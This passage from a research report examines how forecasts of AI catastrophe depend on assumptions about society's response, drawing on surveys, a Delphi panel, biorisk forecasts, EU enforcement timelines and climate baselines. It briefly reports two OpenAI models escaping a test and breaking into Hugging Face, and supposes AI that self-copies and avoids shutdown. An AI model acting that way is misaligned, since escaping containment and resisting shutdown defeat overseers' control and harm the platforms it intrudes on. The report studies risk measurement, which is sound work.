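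The most direct admission of overlooking society's response appears in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The paper reports on an adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics, held in April and May 2023 after the tournament. One worried participant lowered their forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and other measures that society might take. "I did not really include this as part of my original model", the participant wrote.

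A second worried participant, answering the same question, went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, although expectations had already been "fairly high". This person had included a response from the start and came to expect a stronger one as news came in, whereas the first participant had largely left it out. Their opening forecasts of 21% and 25% look comparable, but the first was close to a no-new-intervention figure, at least as far as regulation goes, and the second was an all-things-considered figure.

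A third participant halved a forecast of 60%, partly because it now seemed more likely that countries would coordinate and that developers would slow down or stop. The explanation doesn't make clear whether the participant had already allowed for some chance of this in the 60%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. The omission might never have been noticed if the project hadn't happened to run just after the release of GPT-4, when regulators and the public were starting to react to AI and participants were revising their views about society.

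The participants also assumed different reactions from society when the question was about a warning sign. The organisers asked them to suppose that, by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator concludes that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One worried participant added ten percentage points, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another became a little less worried, because it would mean that people were testing AI well enough to discover the problem. A third expected both a better chance of an adequate policy response and less time to prepare, and couldn't tell which effect would be larger. A sceptic expected the finding to lead people to step up their work on safeguards. All of these answers are consistent with the question, because the organisers had described an event and left its consequences open.

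Different readings of the question probably explain little of the gap between the two groups, which seems too large for that. Rosenberg and colleagues list expectations about how adequately society will respond as one of four main sources of disagreement, alongside how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. If the groups had only been answering different questions, that much discussion should have exposed the mistake and brought their forecasts together, but the forecasts hardly changed. The participant who had left out regulation changed their forecast by only three points after including it.

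*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar view by analysing optimists and pessimists who appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traces their disagreements mainly to different predictions and beliefs about cause and effect, and less to different moral values. This is good evidence that people disagree about substance. But the guests had hours to explain their assumptions, unlike a respondent who types "10%" into a box. Two respondents could disagree about AI for these reasons and also differ on whether to allow for new laws when giving a number.

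### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned people to versions of a question that differed only in the assumption about society's response. Without such a test, the evidence shows that some respondents make different assumptions when the question states none, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many.

The wording of a question can change the answers greatly. A reader of Hadshar's post pointed out that the general public's median estimate of existential risk in the tournament fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, when the organisers phrased the question differently. The phrasings differed in the example probabilities shown and in whether people answered with percentages or odds, but not in what society was assumed to do. A good experiment on society's assumed response therefore has to keep the answer format, the definition of catastrophe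 and the deadline fixed.

It could use four versions of one question, assigned at random:

| Version | What it adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Unstated | Nothing |
| Mention only | New measures by governments, companies and researchers are possible, and respondents should decide for themselves whether to allow for them |
| No new intervention | Respondents should assume that no one adds anything to a described baseline |
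| Response included | Respondents should allow for every new measure they expect |

Comparing the "mention only" version with the unstated version would show whether merely reminding people of regulation changes their answers, as naming loss of control may have done in the AI Impacts surveys.

The comparison of most interest is between the unstated version and the two that give an instruction. If the unstated answers resemble those in the "response included" group, most people already make an all-things-considered forecast, and existing surveys need little reinterpretation. If they resemble the "no new intervention" group, many published figures have been overstating what respondents really expect to happen. Answers in between would suggest a mixture, and the average of each group gives a rough estimate of its composition. Let w be the share of people who ignore new responses when the question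 doesn't mention them. Then

w = (unstated average − response-included average) / (no-new-intervention average − response-included average)

Suppose the mean answers are 27% for the unstated version, 15% with the response included and 55% with no new intervention. Then w is (27 − 15) / (55 − 15), or 30%. The calculation needs means because medians don't combine this way. It also assumes that people who ignore responses would, on average, give the same answers to the two explicit versions as everyone else. That could easily be false. Perhaps the people most inclined to leave out regulation are those who think it would achieve little. The gap between their two answers would then be smaller than average, and the formula would underestimate their share.

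The experimenters could check this by asking people in the unstated group, after they had answered, what they had assumed about governments, companies and researchers. Some would invent an assumption on the spot, as people often do when asked to explain a quick judgement. But if those who said they had left out new measures also gave much higher probabilities, that would support the estimate from the averages.

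The experiment wouldn't need an unusually large sample. In 2023, 2,637 AI researchers answered one of the AI Impacts extinction questions. Dividing that many people evenly among four versions would put about 660 in each group. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points between their average answers, at the usual 5% significance level.

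## How much does the figure move when the same people answer under two assumptions?

The experiment just described would compare different people, but it is easier to ask each person for two probabilities, one under each assumption about society, and see how much the answer changes. Three teams have done something close to this. Society's response reduces the estimated risk by between about a quarter and two-thirds, depending on the study and the kind of average. The pairs of estimates that individuals have given fall within that range. Society's response halves the risk in both Toby Ord's pair and Rohin Shah's original pair.

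### Taking away one community's work

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the answers of 75 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 they invited in August 2020. This is the survey whose mean was 23%, compared with 40% in Bensinger's. Most of it was about which kinds of catastrophe are most likely, but three questions were about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI.

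| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| With no further safety or governance work by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 32% | 25% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and "rationality" here means a mostly online community devoted to clearer thinking. The last question removes these people's future work and money but keeps everything else important the same, including what people believe about how serious and how solvable the problem is. This prevents respondents from reasoning that the community would have quit only if the danger had turned out to be small.

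Without the community's work, the mean rises by 9 points and the median by 15. If the same people answered both questions, the difference between the means is the average of their individual changes, but the difference between the medians needn't match anybody's change. For example, if three people answered 5%, 10% and 60% assuming the work is done, and 10%, 25% and 65% assuming it isn't, the median would rise by 15 points although two of the three moved by only 5. The mean would rise by about 8. The means are therefore the better guide to how much these researchers think the work helps. Going by the means, they think it removes 28% of the risk, compared with 60% going by the medians.

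The 25% assumes that governments, AI companies and researchers outside the community can still respond, so it is not a no-new-intervention figure. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander gave it as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it". That wording also excludes action by regulators and company safety teams, so anyone who thinks they help would give a higher number. Shah's 90% lost its reference to longtermists in much the same way.

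Many respondents were probably also judging their own field, since Clarke and colleagues recruited at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work. If they had said that the field's absence would change nothing, they would have been calling their own careers pointless. But they also knew better than most people what the work consisted of.

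The 50-year limit moved the mean by 11 points, slightly more than the loss of the community did. A survey that states what society will do but sets no deadline would still leave respondents to make a large assumption about the time frame.

Even the question about a catastrophe at any time contained an assumption about society. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this seems to include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a safe AI would have prevented the war. The team had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. Respondents who read the definition closely would have counted disasters from too little AI as well as from too much, but others probably didn't.

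Clarke and colleagues advise caution about their survey's results and say they would do many things differently if they ran it again. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers about the kinds of catastrophe on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die), and the median was 2. There is little reason to think respondents were much surer of the overall probabilities.

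### Twenty-four risks under two scenarios

The largest study of this kind is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study that Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and published in June 2026. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They answered for two scenarios:

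- "Business as Usual" is the baseline described earlier, in which nobody adds measures specific to AI.
- In "Pragmatic Mitigations", organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Saeri and colleagues kept these descriptions short on purpose, so as not to anchor experts on a number such as a share of GDP.

For each risk and scenario, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The levels covered ten areas, including infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. Deaths and money were the two easiest to measure.

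| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

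"Catastrophic" therefore starts far below the events in most of the surveys discussed so far. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold, a tenth of the world's population, is about 800 times higher in deaths. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. One expert on the panel pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, their lost pay alone would reach $100 billion, and that this could happen in a future that is good for society overall. Others thought losses from scams and cyberattacks had already passed the threshold. These probabilities are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

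The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, but only 5 with pragmatic mitigations. The table gives the panel's average probabilities for four of the highest risks and for misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values).

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
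| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing that leads to unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The fall from 18 risks to 5 makes the changes look larger than they are, because a risk that slipped from 11% to 9% would count as one of the thirteen that dropped out. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across it. The share of risk removed is more informative, and it is between two-fifths and three-fifths for the risks in the table.

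Experts rated only the risks they knew about. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 125 for misalignment. The same group considered both scenarios within each row of the table, so the fall isn't due to different people answering. Comparisons between rows are less reliable, because someone who studies monopolies may have a different idea of what "pragmatic" measures can do than someone who studies computer security.

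Neither column is an overall forecast, and the data can't provide one because Saeri and colleagues don't appear to have asked how likely either scenario was. For dangerous capabilities, someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would forecast about 17%, and someone who gave the mitigation scenario a 20% chance would forecast 19.6%. A forecast could also fall outside the range from 12% to 21.5%, since the scenarios don't cover every possibility. Governments might spend far more than looks cost-effective, or companies might drop precautions they now take.

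### Epidemics, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute used more specific conditions in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which examined whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people make biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and what governments and companies did about it.

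| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The institute calls the 0.3% a "baseline", but it has no condition attached, so in this report's terms it is an all-things-considered figure. It quadruples when respondents assume that AI has the ability to make influenza. When they also assume the safeguards, the higher figure falls by 68%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

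The safeguards have two parts. One makes it harder to "jailbreak" AI models, meaning to trick them into ignoring their restrictions. The other is a law requiring companies that manufacture DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute post about the same study, lists only these in its key findings. It later adds that leading models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download and modify them. That is a much bigger demand than better protection against jailbreaking, and anyone quoting the 0.4% figure ought to mention it.

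Readers can also measure the change from the wrong starting figure. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the risk in the influenza scenario falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards, a drop of 0.85 percentage points. The abstract gives 0.3%, then 1.5%, then 0.4%, so readers might subtract 0.4% from 1.5% and conclude that the drop is 1.1 points.

Even this may understate how much the experts think safeguards reduce the risk. The institute's description of the 1.25% condition doesn't rule safeguards out, so an expert could have allowed for some chance that they would exist. An expert who gives the median answers and thinks the safeguards 40% likely must put the risk without them at about 1.8%, since 0.4 × 0.4% + 0.6 × 1.8% is roughly 1.25%. The safeguards would then reduce the risk from about 1.8% to 0.4%. To measure their effect directly, researchers have to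 tell experts to assume there are none.

One of the conditions turned out to be true already. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the top virologists. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Going by the median answers, an expert who learned the result should have moved from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless the news made them doubt that the test measured anything dangerous. If the institute had collected only the 0.3% estimate, the result would have made it out of date without showing what should replace it.

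### Belief in the remedy, or a tidy pair of answers

People who answer for business as usual and then for a world with mitigations can tell which number should be lower. Giving the same number twice might look careless or suggest that they think all efforts are useless. Some people may therefore lower their second answer mainly to look consistent, and the gap will then overstate how much they think mitigations help. The gap may also be too small, because working out a fresh probability for a different world is hard, and people may instead adjust their first answer too little.

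The Delphi study gives some reason to suspect that the experts lowered their ratings out of habit. On its scale from 1 to 5, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks. I would be surprised if cheap measures helped about equally against scams, data-centre pollution and AI with goals of its own. A panel that took a customary amount off every rating would produce a similarly narrow range. But averaging over dozens of experts and rating all harms on only five levels would also hide real differences, so I would not rely too heavily on this.

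One expert on the panel, commenting on overreliance on AI, noticed that the shift between the two scenarios was about five percentage points and asked "how much cognitive bias" there is in choosing a round number like that. Another expert, writing about the loss of human agency, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. That expert explained the remaining 5% by saying that low-cost controls seldom deal with a gradual loss of human influence, but did not explain why the controls should remove exactly half the risk.

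The procedure kept both scenarios in view. In the later rounds, experts' earlier answers were already filled in, so a difference between their answers for the two scenarios in September would remain in November unless they changed it. An example of the feedback they received groups other people's comments on the two scenarios under the heading "Both Scenarios".

Other comments show experts thinking about what particular measures would do. One who worried about misalignment expected much of the improvement to come from slower AI progress and from rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. Another thought mitigations would do little about the concentration of power because they "target safety, not competition" and because antitrust cases move slowly. The averages fit that argument, since power centralisation fell by 7 points while competitive dynamics, which started at a similar level,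 fell by nearly 10. A habit of lowering every estimate alike wouldn't produce that difference, although chance might, because only 80 experts claimed knowledge of power centralisation and 68 of competitive dynamics.

Saeri and colleagues also noticed that the highest risks tended to fall furthest in percentage points. They offer three possible reasons: experts may find those risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high numbers may have more room to fall. Their design can't distinguish between these reasons, or rule out that experts wanted to give a sensible-looking pair of answers. The downward shift was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but it would also be significant if most of the panel lowered their answers out of habit.

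The epidemic study is more convincing because its safeguards work in ways an expert can think through. A company that checks its orders can refuse to sell dangerous DNA however good the buyer's AI is. Still, the experts had also given a figure of 0.3% with no conditions, and they may have seen it as the natural level for the risk to return to once the AI problem was dealt with. With both safeguards in place, their estimates returned close to 0.3% whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza. Either the experts thought the safeguards would stop nearly everyone, or they treated "safeguards" as a cue to undo the increase they had attributed to AI.

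The estimated reduction is also suspiciously often about half, which is a natural guess for someone who believes a remedy will help but has no idea how much. Ord considered everything humanity is likely to do, Shah considered the work of longtermists, and the Delphi panel considered a set of inexpensive measures. These remedies are very different, yet each is estimated to remove about half of the risk, at least for most of the Delphi risks in the table.

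Randomizing the order of the questions would help to separate what respondents believe from how they react to being asked both. Half of the respondents would see business as usual first, and the rest would see mitigations first, so everyone would give their first answer before seeing the other scenario. Suppose the first answers average 20% for business as usual and 14% for mitigations, but the two answers from each respondent differ by ten points on average. Then about four of the ten points come from seeing the scenarios together. The survey could also include a remedy that hardly anyone believes in, such as a declaration with no means of enforcement. If that lowers the answers as much as a serious law does, the respondents are probably reacting to the form of the question.

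Comparing the first answers of two groups, each starting with a different scenario, takes many people. For dangerous capabilities under business as usual, the Delphi study's 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, with at most 120 experts answering. If answers vary as much in both scenarios, comparing two groups of 60 would leave an uncertainty of more than nine percentage points either way, about as large as the drop between scenarios. Cutting that to four points would take nearly 700 experts in total for this one risk. A Delphi panel could hardly manage that across 24 risks, but a large survey could manage it for one. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a single version of the AI Impacts extinction question.

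## What should "no new intervention" mean?

A forecaster who says that society's response will halve the risk of an AI catastrophe needs an estimate of the risk without that response. People describe that situation as "no new intervention", "business as usual" or "by default", but they use these phrases for at least four different assumptions. A forecaster could give a different probability under each without changing their beliefs about AI or politics.

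### Four baselines

The most literal assumption is frozen effort, where the people, money and precautions that go into reducing the danger stay at today's level. Ord's business-as-usual estimate of 1 in 3 makes this assumption. But "today's level" is ambiguous unless the question specifies how effort is measured. If AI companies grow tenfold and the number of safety researchers stays the same, effort is constant in headcount but falls by nine-tenths as a share of the industry.

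Under frozen rules, only laws and government policies stay the same. Companies and researchers keep changing how they work, and may spend more on safety every year. The Harvard survey, which told respondents to assume little "external intervention", comes close to this. So does the "Light-Touch" scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which resembles today's world.

Under a continued trend, effort and policy both keep growing at their recent pace. Readers who haven't seen a definition may take "business as usual" to mean this, since another year of growth is usual for a firm that has grown every year. None of the surveys discussed so far defines its baseline this way.

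A survey can also leave out one group's work and let everyone else react as they normally would. Clarke and colleagues left out the work of people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, and Rohin Shah's preferred version of his 90% estimate leaves out the work of longtermists.

| Baseline | What can still change | Closest wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen effort | AI itself and how people use it | Ord's business as usual |
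| Frozen rules | Companies' and researchers' own safety work | The Harvard survey; the "Light-Touch" scenario |
| Continued trend | Everything, at its recent pace | None |
| One group absent | Everything except that group's work | Clarke and colleagues; Shah |

The definition in the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, can be read two ways. Under it, existing practices continue but no measures specific to AI are added. Many companies make a practice of adding a safeguard whenever something goes wrong, which the first condition seems to allow and the second seems to forbid. One expert could therefore have assumed that companies would keep adding safeguards (frozen effort), and another that they would not (something nearer to frozen rules).

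### One forecaster, four answers

A hypothetical forecaster, D, thinks the risk would be 50% if nobody did anything about the danger. D then adjusts that estimate for the things people do, one at a time.

| Assumption | D's reasoning | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen effort | Today's effort removes a fifth of the 50% | 40% |
| Frozen rules | Growth in companies' and researchers' own safety work removes a quarter of the 40% | 30% |
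| Continued trend | New laws, arriving at the recent pace, remove a fifth of the 30% | 24% |
| All things considered | There is an even chance of a faster response, which would halve the 24% | 18% |

The last row uses the identity from the start of this report, where R is a response faster than the trend: 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.18.

D expects an 18% risk with everybody's work included, and thinks the longtermists' share of that work removes a tenth of the risk that would exist without it. If only the longtermists were absent, the risk would therefore be 0.18 / 0.9, or 20%. This is the lowest of D's four baseline figures because governments, companies and all other researchers would still respond.

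D can now consistently say that the expected response removes 55%, 40%, 25% or 10% of the risk, depending on whether the comparison is with 40%, 30%, 24% or 20%. A reader who saw the 55% in one survey and the 10% in another would probably think they came from people with opposite views of politics. Real studies need the same caution. Going by the means, Clarke and colleagues' respondents expected a smaller reduction than Ord's two figures imply. But their comparison removed only one community's work, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that they were more pessimistic about what people can do.

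### Repairs, unenforced laws and accidents

Suppose an AI system sometimes deletes customers' files, the customers complain, and the company fixes the fault to keep their business. If the fix makes AI safer, it is a societal response, whatever the motive. Whether it is a new one depends on the baseline. Under frozen rules, the fix counts as ordinary practice. Under frozen effort, existing staff can make the fix, but the company can't create a new department for such work.

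This can greatly change the answer. Shah's optimism rested mainly on repairs of this kind. Without them, he would be estimating the risk in a world where AI companies ignore their own faults, and his figure would presumably be much higher.

It is easier for a survey to sort measures by what people do than by their motives. For example, the baseline could include any repair or safeguard that a company adopts without a new legal requirement. Sorting by motive would put commercial repairs in the baseline and leave safety measures out, but the two motives are often mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, uses competition for staff to spread good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that after a few such messages those companies become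 much more interested in it. A company that then adopts the practice is taking a safety measure for a commercial reason.

Laws raise a different difficulty, because a legislature can pass a law years before anyone enforces it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside products that the EU already regulates.

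The most workable rule is to count every law that has passed, with its timetable as of the baseline date. Legislators would have to act again to stop such a law from taking effect, which would be a change. The postponement shows that they sometimes do, so a frozen baseline is not a worst case. If D expected governments to repeal or delay more rules than they add, D's all-things-considered figure could be higher than D's figure for frozen rules.

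Even a law in force can be enforced to different degrees. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026. A respondent who assumes the law will be applied as written will give a lower risk than one who assumes that 36 people will be trying to apply it.

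The hardest case is the reaction to a serious accident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, and urged the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively. In September, a group of organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the US Senate for binding safety standards, in a letter that cited the summer's incidents.

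Under frozen rules, the AI Office may use the powers it already has, but Congress may not create new standards. Frozen effort is hard to picture, because respondents have to imagine accidents getting worse while nobody does more in response. The meaning of a continued trend depends on the period a forecaster extrapolates from. Someone who starts from the summer of 2026 will expect far more lawmaking than someone who starts from 2025.

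Assuming that one kind of group stops work doesn't avoid the problem either. The letter's signatories included the Future of Life Institute, where Clarke and colleagues had looked for respondents, and general campaigning organisations such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether the general organisations would still write to the Senate about AI escaping human control if groups like the Future of Life Institute stopped work.

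Ord expects much of society's response to come from fright, so a single line in the question about accidents could account for most of the gap between a respondent's two figures. If the question assumes that rules are frozen, the simplest instruction is that regulators may respond to an accident in any way the law already allows.

### Why the baseline needs a date

All these instructions refer to powers and laws that "already" exist, and in 2026 those changed within months.

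| | 1 August 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU fines for providers of general-purpose models | Not yet possible | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's next big training run | No delay announced | Delayed to January |
| US deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors | None | 31 December |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Not yet public | Public, but not law |

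*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the fines among several powers, which include the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them. Suppose D thinks that enforcement removes a twentieth of the risk. If the baseline includes only laws that are already enforceable, D's frozen-rules figure drops from 30% to 28.5% on 2 August. D has learned nothing that day, because the date was already in the law, and D's all-things-considered figure stays at 18%. Including laws with their timetables in the baseline avoids this false drop.

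Read literally, a baseline that froze existing practice on 4 December would keep Anthropic's delayed training run paused forever. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's announcement. Amodei says the company put off the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. A respondent could sensibly assume instead that Anthropic keeps the higher standard it now requires before training, and starts the run when it meets that standard.

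One reader of that post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training some models and be moving to the next stage of its normal cycle, in which case nothing new happened. Forecasters who accept that the delay was real can still disagree about its value. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. This disagreement doesn't harm a survey, because the baseline only has to specify what happens, and respondents can judge how much it matters.

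None of the bills in Congress is law, so freezing the rules excludes them all. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A baseline that listed only statutes would therefore leave out something the government already does. The SAFE AI Act would bring back the problem of unenforced laws, because the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later.

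If a baseline has no date, readers can also mistake an old one for a current one. The Delphi experts answered in late 2025, but someone reading their study in December 2026 may take "existing practices" to include the EU's new powers. The experts also had to guess whether enforcement due to start in August 2026 counted as existing or additional.

Dates also help explain why a figure has changed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord writes that humanity lowered the risk from climate change by cutting emissions below business as usual, but that the estimated risk also fell because scientists found evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than they had feared. A survey on AI could separate these two causes by reusing the old baseline. Suppose D's frozen-rules figure was 30% in December 2026, and a year later D gives 26% for the rules of December 2026 and 23% for the rules of December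 2027. Four points of the drop then come from what D learned during the year, and three from the new rules.

### How a climate scenario became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have already argued at length over an undated baseline. Before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) 2014 report, they developed four greenhouse gas scenarios. The highest, RCP8.5, combines heavy fossil fuel use with no climate policy and leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100.

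Hausfather and Peters (2020), in the *Nature* comment *Emissions*, argue that RCP8.5 explored an unlikely, high-risk future. But many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated it as the likely result of carrying on as before. By 2020, carrying on as before included the climate policies that countries had since adopted, under which Hausfather and Peters put warming at around 3°C. People were using one label for two baselines, a world with no policy and a world with present policy. In D's case, the equivalent mistake would be to quote the 50% for a world where nobody does anything as the figure for frozen rules, which is 30%.

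Other climate scientists thought the complaint overdone, or worried about its effects. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, accepted the IPCC's suggestion to drop the term but called the change "not very substantive". That judgement is reasonable for climate models, which calculate warming from quantities of gas regardless of what the scenario is called. But survey respondents have only the wording to go on, so a misleading label can change their answers.

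A paper by Schwalm and colleagues, which the research platform TABLE summarises, defended RCP8.5 on its merits. It found that, of the four scenarios, RCP8.5 best matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020, and that it fits current and stated policies well up to 2050. The paper separates "business as usual", which includes only policies already in place, from "business as intended", which adds policies governments have announced but not yet implemented. Even if the defence is right, a scenario can fit until 2050 and be inaccurate for 2100, so a baseline needs an end date as well as a starting date.

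### Ord's objection

According to Shah, Ord thinks it clearer not to condition on anything, because it is usually unclear what exactly one is conditioning on. The EU's timetable and Anthropic's delay give that objection plenty of support. A baseline with a date and a list of what it includes might answer it. Frozen rules are the best candidate for a general survey, because anyone can look up which laws existed on a given day. For a forecast to the end of 2030, the instructions might be:

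- Laws and government policies stay as they were on 4 December 2026, and laws that have already passed take effect on the dates set by then.
- Governments keep up their informal practices, such as American review of advanced models before release.
- Regulators may use all their existing powers, including after an accident.
- Companies and researchers may repair faults and expand their own safety work.
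- No government adds, strengthens, weakens or repeals a measure that affects AI.

This settles how to treat the company that repairs its product, the postponed European rules and the bills in Congress. Respondents still have to predict how much companies will do voluntarily, but that uncertainty doesn't make the condition ambiguous. The result should also be called something like "the risk with no new laws or policies", because "no new intervention" would suggest that companies do nothing new either.

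The list works less well over longer periods. A respondent can imagine governments leaving AI policy alone for four years. But many published estimates run to 2100, and no one can clearly imagine every government leaving its AI laws untouched for 74 years while the technology transforms the economy. Better wording can't fix that, so Ord's objection largely stands for questions about periods that long.

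A question that leaves out the condition is still ambiguous. The worried forecaster who had "not really" included regulation was answering a question of this kind. Ord's preferred kind of figure is clear only if respondents are told to allow for every response they expect from society.

Ord did like one condition, "without action from longtermists", when he and Shah discussed it in person. It is easier to imagine over a century because the rest of the world can still react to events. But it also needs a date to make clear whether it removes only longtermists' future work or also the work they already do.

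## How much of the response should the question spell out?

Laws frozen as they are today are fairly easy to describe because they already exist. Anyone who asks about the risk if society responds has to invent the response, and can describe it in a few words or a few pages.

### Short labels and detailed packages

The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With no description, some experts might have assumed the best possible efforts and others the worst. The study kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a number such as a share of GDP. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and few experts on privacy or scams could say what that would buy. A detailed description would also have included guesses about future policy that experts might reasonably reject.

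Six people who tried out the survey while thinking aloud took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures, as the team intended. But this shows only that they agreed on how ambitious the measures were. Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may have imagined different policy packages, and the experts' comments suggest that they did. On misalignment, some proposed research on AI's values and controls that keep a human in command. Another expected much of the improvement to come from slower AI progress, though companies could do all of that research without slowing down.

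The panel's averages don't show whether the experts pictured the same mitigations. Its average estimate of the risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with mitigations, was 12%. Every expert could have pictured the same moderate package, or half could have pictured a weak one that leaves a 16% risk and half a strong one that leaves 8%. In the second case, a minister who enacted the weak package and relied on the average would underestimate the risk.

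Even slight rephrasing has changed numerical answers by 4 to 15%, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*. The paper also distinguishes four kinds of unclear wording, all of which can occur in questions about society's response to AI.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Cost-effective" efforts | Define the term, with numbers if possible |
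| Dependence on context | "Existing practices" | Give the date and the background |
| Ambiguity | "Business as usual", which can mean frozen effort or a continued trend | Choose one meaning and state it |
| Too little detail | "Pragmatic" measures, with none named | Describe the measures |

Spelling out the details worked well for researchers studying *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They described in detail how processing plants handle broiler chickens, so that all the experts would base their estimates on the same procedure. The researchers could describe plants that already exist, but someone writing a question about a future treaty would have to guess every detail.

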